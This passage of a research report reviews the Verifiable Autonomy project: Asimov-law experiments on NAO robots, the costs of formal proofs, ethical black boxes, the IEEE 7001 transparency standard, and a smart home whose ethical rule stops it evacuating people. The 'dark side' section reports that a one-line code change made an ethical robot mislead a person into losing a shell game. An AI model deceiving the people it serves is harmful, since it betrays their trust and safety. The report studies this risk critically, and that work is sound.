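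The planner only works for this kind of scene. Its three points are the earliest place where the robot can reach the human's path in time and two places further along that path. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not generalise well, and suggest a machine-learning method that would search for good plans. They note that this method would need to combine the measurements into an overall score, which they had just removed from the decision module.

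They used Asimov's three laws as a test code because the laws are simple and well known, not because they thought robots should follow them. The decision module compares tasks first by how far they leave the human from danger, then by how close they bring the robot to where the human has ordered it to go, and finally by how far they leave the robot from danger. As with the aircraft's ranked concerns, the first measure on which two tasks differ decides between them. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both are good enough, so leaving an already safe human a few centimetres further from danger does not override an order.

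### The five NAO experiments

The arena contained a "dangerous" object and a "safe" one. A second NAO played the human and walked at half the ethical robot's speed. The ethical robot recalculated its options about once a second.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Human stands still; robot's own goal is the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
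| Obedience | Human stands still and orders the robot to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| Save human | Human walks towards the dangerous object; robot's own goal is the safe one | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| Save human and obey | Human walks towards the dangerous object and has ordered the robot there | Intercepted the human, then obeyed |
| Save human with extra rules | As in "save human", with rules about waiting and walking | Intercepted the human closer to the danger, directly on the path |

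The extra rules applied only when Asimov's laws did not rank one task above another. If the human was far from danger, the robot preferred to arrive early and wait, which left more room for errors in its predictions. If the human was close to danger, it preferred a short walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

For each experiment, Bremner and colleagues show one trial that they describe as representative of several. They report no success rates, so the experiments show that the robot can behave as intended but not how reliably it does so. They also did not repeat the dilemma with two humans, in which the e-puck had failed.

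The simulation assumed that the human would walk in a straight line to an object, unaware of which objects were dangerous. Even in this controlled setting, its estimates of walking time were wrong, and in the "save human" trial the robot met the human from the side rather than on the path. The robot corrected for the error in time by replanning repeatedly, partly because it was twice as fast as the human. A real person who stopped, turned or ran would be harder to predict.

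### Three properties and the cost of proving them

The researchers proved three properties of the decision module, one for each of Asimov's laws. Each compares the selected task with an alternative:

- **First law:** if the selected task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would put the human in greater danger.
- **Second law:** if the alternative would bring the robot closer to where the human ordered it to go, it would also put the human in more danger.
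- **Third law:** if the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either put the human in more danger or leave the robot further from where it was ordered to go.

The proofs were quick with two candidate tasks, but three produced so many combinations that the researchers stopped the check after a week. They completed it only after adding assumptions that reduced the number of cases.

| Candidate tasks | Added assumptions | States explored | Time for each property |
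|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | no | not completed | abandoned after a week |
| 3 | yes | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The computation needed rises so steeply because the checker has to consider every possible result for every pair of tasks. On each of the three measures, one task may be better, worse or equal, and the comparison of walking distance or waiting time has two possible results, so one pair can compare in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 ways. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations, and five tasks form ten pairs, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷.

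The robot compared the three tasks that its planner added with the two objects that its controller had already proposed, making five in total. Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three, but proofs for three tasks do not directly cover the rescues in the experiments. If the comparisons are consistent, the result probably extends to five tasks, but that needs a separate argument.

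### The added assumptions

Without assumptions, the checker included cases that make no sense, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then the best, so the program selects none. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot always eventually selects a task, AJPF quickly found a counterexample of this kind.

They therefore assumed that the comparisons are transitive (if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3) and that no two tasks can each beat the other. With these assumptions, they proved in about three days that the robot always selects a task. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the assumptions follow from the ordinary behaviour of distances and times if no two tasks have exactly the same value on any measure. An exact tie is unlikely with real measurements,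 but the program cannot resolve one, and the researchers leave that to future work.

For assumptions that may fail in practice, they propose monitoring the robot as it runs. They point to a method in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same description of the environment for the proof and the monitor. If the monitor detects something outside the description, the proof no longer applies, and the system could hand control to a person or a fail-safe. Such a monitor would catch inconsistent comparisons, though it would miss a prediction that was consistent but wrong unless the description also covered how people move.

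### What the proofs leave out

In the 2019 proofs, AJPF checked a model extracted from the Python code, not the program that runs. Bremner and colleagues say they therefore had the slowness of this type of checking without its main benefit, and they recommend building a checker that works on Python directly. The extraction was at least automatic, unlike the manual rewriting of 2015. To automate it, they wrote the decision module with a library called BDIPython and restricted the kinds of Python code the module could contain.

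The model also treats the comparisons as inputs. AJPF explores the case where task 1 is safer for the human than task 2, but does not check the code that measures the distances, applies the thresholds and makes the comparison. The paper's formal definition of the comparisons is the wrong way round, so that the task leaving the human closer to danger counts as better. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the robot behaved correctly. But if the same mistake had been in the code, all three proofs would still have succeeded.

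### The "dark side" argument

During this work, two members of the Bristol team began to doubt whether anyone should build such robots. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) argue that a robot that can protect people must be able to predict what will harm them, and that anyone who controls the robot can use this ability against them.

The researchers demonstrated this with two NAOs, one standing in for a human, playing a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The ethical robot had the right answer, predicted which answer the "human" was about to choose, and pointed out the correct one if that choice was wrong. The researchers then changed a single line of code that determined whose benefit counted and how. One change made the robot compete for the prize, and another made it mislead the "human" into losing.

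Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could happen outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose harmful settings, or an attacker could alter the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings, encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but Vanderelst and Winfield do not expect these measures to stop a determined attacker.

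The experiment alone does not establish that ethical robots are especially dangerous, since anyone who can rewrite a robot's software can make it misbehave. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". Their case also depends on the claim that a robot with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon than an ordinary robot, because a few rules determine its behaviour. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the two kinds of robot.

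Formal verification offers only partial protection. Repeating the 2019 proofs would reveal that someone had changed the order of the laws, but not that someone had reversed the comparisons the laws rely on. A proof about the original program also does not apply to a robot running an altered one.

The researchers became more doubtful about ethical robots over time. In a preprint of the same paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) advocated ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. In the 2018 version, they expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) added that designers must still make every robot as unlikely as possible to cause ethical harm, even if the robot does not reason about ethics. As of July 2025, Winfield (2025), in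 *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, knew of no ethical robots in real-world use and thought it unlikely there would be any for some years.

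## Standards and research that followed

Winfield came to doubt that robots should make ethical decisions, but he still argued that people must be able to find out why a robot acted as it did. He pursued this through a proposal for a robot flight recorder and an international standard on transparency. Dennis and Fisher kept working on verification, and increasingly on what a proof about an ethical machine should establish.

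### A flight recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an ethical black box, which records their inputs and decisions, just as aircraft carry flight data recorders. They argued that investigators would need this log to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident and to establish who was responsible. They acknowledge part of their funding from UWE's share of the Verifiable Autonomy grant, so the proposal counts as work of the project.

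In an article for bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Marina Jirotka of Oxford gives the example of an elderly woman who lives with a care robot. Someone finds her unconscious on the floor, with the robot bumping aimlessly around. To learn what happened, her family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which may have no record either. Jirotka stresses that a recorder alone does not make robots safe. Investigators would have to combine the log with evidence from witnesses and experts, in a process that the public sees as impartial.

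In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues considered who would need to read the log. The work grew out of a seminar of philosophers and engineers, and Verifiable Autonomy supported Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's contribution. Charisi and colleagues wanted the box to record the successive states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could see exactly why it made a wrong decision. Lawyers and expert witnesses would need the same data, and would also need to know how the robot's reasoning works, which manufacturers might want to keep secret. Charisi and colleagues did not settle which data to record, how often and for how long, or how to protect people's privacy.

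### The draft specification

The detailed design of the ethical black box came from RoboTIPS, a separate EPSRC project at Oxford and Bristol. Its researchers built and tested recorders for several robots, including the e-puck, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published version 0.1 of an open specification in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) and asked for comments. The specification covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

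The recorder can run inside the robot's controller or as a separate program connected over a network. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. It stores:

- one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it
- one record that gives the number and dates of the stored entries
- a series of operational entries, which can include motor commands, sensor readings, images, sound, users' commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them

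When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The suggested default is to log movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds. The two-second interval is slow for Winfield's own ethical robots, which recalculated their options about once a second or faster.

A bigger problem for investigators is that almost every field in an operational entry is optional. The entry must have times and a checksum, but it need not have any sensor readings, decisions or reasons. This makes the recorder easy to fit to simple robots, but a manufacturer could follow the specification and still omit the record of reasoning that Charisi and colleagues considered crucial.

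The draft also offers little protection against tampering. Winfield and colleagues define the recorder as secure, but they specify a non-cryptographic checksum. Such a checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new checksum to match. The draft sets no rules about who may read the log, which may contain pictures and sound from inside someone's home.

Winfield and colleagues suggest that the log could also help a robot answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the rule that data flows only one way.

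### The IEEE transparency standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) authorised work on a transparency standard in December 2016 under the project name P7001. Its standards board approved the standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and Winfield as chair of the working group. The work overlapped with the Verifiable Autonomy grant, but an IEEE committee produced the standard and finished it almost three years after the grant ended.

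*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard and defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a person with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to that person. Because people need different information, the standard has separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

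Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is demonstrably present. For accident investigators, the draft levels for robots were roughly as follows, with each level adding to the one before:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A data logger records sensor inputs, users' commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
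| 3 | The logger follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | The logger also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log |

The recorder in the NAO robots logged the reasons for decisions, as level 4 requires. But level 4 also requires the recorder to follow an existing standard, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. The RoboTIPS specification could serve as that standard, although a robot using it would reach level 3 only if its maker included the optional record of decisions.

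For users, level 1 requires a manual, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if …?" In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to produce, but a plausible story composed after the event would not meet the standard's definition of transparency, which requires an explanation to be honest and relevant to the real causes. Charisi and colleagues had doubted that very complex learned systems could be explained this way, because any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out most of the factors behind the decision.

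Formal verification is most relevant to the requirements for safety certifiers. The lowest level requires documents showing how the designers verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything else a certifier needs to repeat the work. The Liverpool group's agents suit this well because a certifier could read their plans and rerun the model checker.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a robot needs only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want an assessment to give the level for each group. They illustrate this with two fictional products. A robot teddy bear reaches level 2 for accident investigators because it has a data logger. A vacuum cleaner for hospitals needs level 3, and its makers explain that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because it has few behaviours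 and does not learn.

There is little evidence that the standard is in use. Charlesworth and Singh used it to study how designers understand transparency and how closely their views match its recommendations, but not to assess a working product. Winfield and colleagues had named two signs of success, which were application to real systems and more detailed versions for fields such as vehicles and healthcare. IEEE lists no further standards or active projects from the same working group.

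### Later grants and a framework for certification

Dennis and Fisher both moved from Liverpool to Manchester, Dennis by July 2021 and Fisher by 2024. In their 2024 paper on specifying agent ethics, they credit Verifiable Autonomy alongside several other grants, including the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Verifiability Node (EP/V026801/1), a later project on computational agent responsibility, and a Royal Academy of Engineering scheme for chairs in emerging technologies. The Verifiability Node, a later grant on the same subject, is the closest to a successor. The Liverpool group's work on robots for nuclear sites and for space came from parallel projects, research hubs that started while Verifiable Autonomy was still running.

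In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues asked how a regulator could approve a machine that makes its own decisions. They divided such a system into three layers: low-level reactions, rules, and the principles that apply when rules are not enough. Regulators can then ask for different evidence about each layer. This extends the earlier division between pilot and autopilot by separating the pilot's rules from the judgement needed to depart from them.

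Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. One car may exceed the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, and another because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cars behave alike, but an engineer would have to correct them differently. A rational agent's explicit beliefs and goals distinguish the two cases.

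Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards had little to do with autonomy or uncertainty, and that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. The Highway Code study by Alves, Dennis and Fisher began to address this problem, but covered only three junction rules. Fisher and colleagues also excluded the question of what makes a decision good, so their framework can help a regulator decide whether a machine follows its principles, but not what those principles should be.

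### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher reject the view that a system is correct by construction, and needs no further verification, if the people affected approve an explicit list of values and priorities. Their objection comes from a problem they encountered in their own work.

The problem arose in Juno, a system that runs several ethical theories inside the MCAPL framework. Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues had presented Juno in 2021 in research on ethical reasoning in changing contexts, a difficulty that the aircraft agent Ethan had not solved. Parts of a system's ethical model can have conditions for when they apply. The model checker can then test whether the system respects important values in every context.

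In the example, a smart home is on fire at night. It can turn on the lights, tell people to evacuate, do both or do neither. Dennis and Fisher programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad consequences. An action is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
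3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The total value of the consequences is positive.

"The lights are on" has a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" has a value of 10. People leave only if the house tells them to and they can see.

| Action | Do people get out? | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0 |
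| Lights only | no | −1 |
| Evacuation call only | no, it is too dark | 0 |
| Both | yes | 9 |

Doing both is clearly best, but the principle forbids it. The program treats one thing as a cause of another if the second would not happen without the first. Without the lights, people could not see, would not leave and would not be safe, so the lights count as a cause of the rescue. Since the lights also have a negative value, they are a bad means to a good end, which breaks condition 4. The other three options break condition 5, so the house has no permissible action and does not evacuate anyone.

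The developers had not foreseen this. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders could easily miss it too, even if they had approved every line of the model. The team behind the 2021 paper could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that it would play no part in helping people escape.

That repair may not be enough for the simplified model in their paper. The only intended consequences it lists are the lights being on and people leaving the house, and neither has a positive value. If unlisted values are zero, doing both still breaks condition 3. The omission may come from simplifying the example for publication, but it illustrates their point that a short, readable model can have consequences that even experts overlook.

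### What there is to prove

Dennis and Fisher propose proving two separate things about an ethical machine. One is that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, as in the proofs about the NAO robot and Asimov's laws. The other is that the theory and values give acceptable results in particular scenarios. For the smart home, this meant trying to prove that it would evacuate people from a fire regardless of the time of day or other circumstances.

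The smart home example shows why both are necessary. Its program applied the principle of double effect correctly, so a proof of the implementation would have succeeded, and only the scenario could reveal that the result was unacceptable. Dennis and Fisher compare this to the engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build.

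A supporter of stakeholder approval could reply that the developers should have collected people's requirements more carefully. Dennis and Fisher answer that this is not always possible, for instance when a system learns its users' values after it enters service. The smart home is a convincing counterexample to the claim that approval is sufficient. But it does not reduce the need for human judgement, because somebody still has to choose the scenarios and decide the right answer in each.

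That is easy when a house is on fire but much harder in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People disagree about many versions of it, and small changes in the description change their answers. Proofs about scenarios can therefore rule out clear mistakes but cannot settle moral disagreements. Dennis and Fisher present their two categories as a first step and ask other researchers to develop a more systematic account.

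Charisi and colleagues discuss a different approach, the "ethical Turing test", in which a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas. The machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The test works even for a system whose reasons nobody can read, but it covers only the dilemmas included and takes the ethicist's answers as the standard. Charisi and colleagues note that the long-standing objections to the original Turing test also apply to this version.

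They also conceded that formally verifying the whole of a complex system was probably unrealistic. Researchers could prove properties of its core parts and its outputs, and these proofs would be one kind of evidence among several. Regulators, manufacturers or users could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, provided they knew how much of the system the proofs covered.

### Systems that learn

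One of the project's objectives was to verify systems that learn. By 2017, Charisi and colleagues expected learning to be one of the main limits of both formal verification and testing, especially when a machine learns new ethical principles. Before researchers could apply the project's kind of proof, they would need to express in explicit symbols what the machine had learned. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues still described verifying learning systems as a subject of current research. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher wrote that formal verification of ethics learned purely from data might be beyond current capabilities, and suggested testing instead.

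Dennis and Fisher propose a hybrid as a future possibility but do not report a working version. The machine would learn its users' priorities or rules and store them in explicit form. Whenever these changed, it would check itself again against standard scenarios and warn people if the new preferences conflicted with accepted ethics. The existing tools could probably handle the explicit part, because a learned ranking has the same form as one that a person has written. These tools could not show that the machine had learned its users' values correctly.

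Learning would not avoid the problem of choosing an ethical theory either. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers still decide which features of a situation the machine takes into account. Designers who train it on the consequences of actions and leave out people's motives have already taken a position on what matters morally.

The project's main proofs about aircraft, platoons and ethical robots all concern decision rules that people wrote, so the project largely did not meet its objective for learning systems. Relying on human-written rules limits the method more in 2026 than it did in 2017, because the most capable AI agents now use large neural networks for their decisions. A designer can still place a small, readable agent in charge of such a network and verify that agent. The proof would take the network's outputs as given, as it does with sensor readings.
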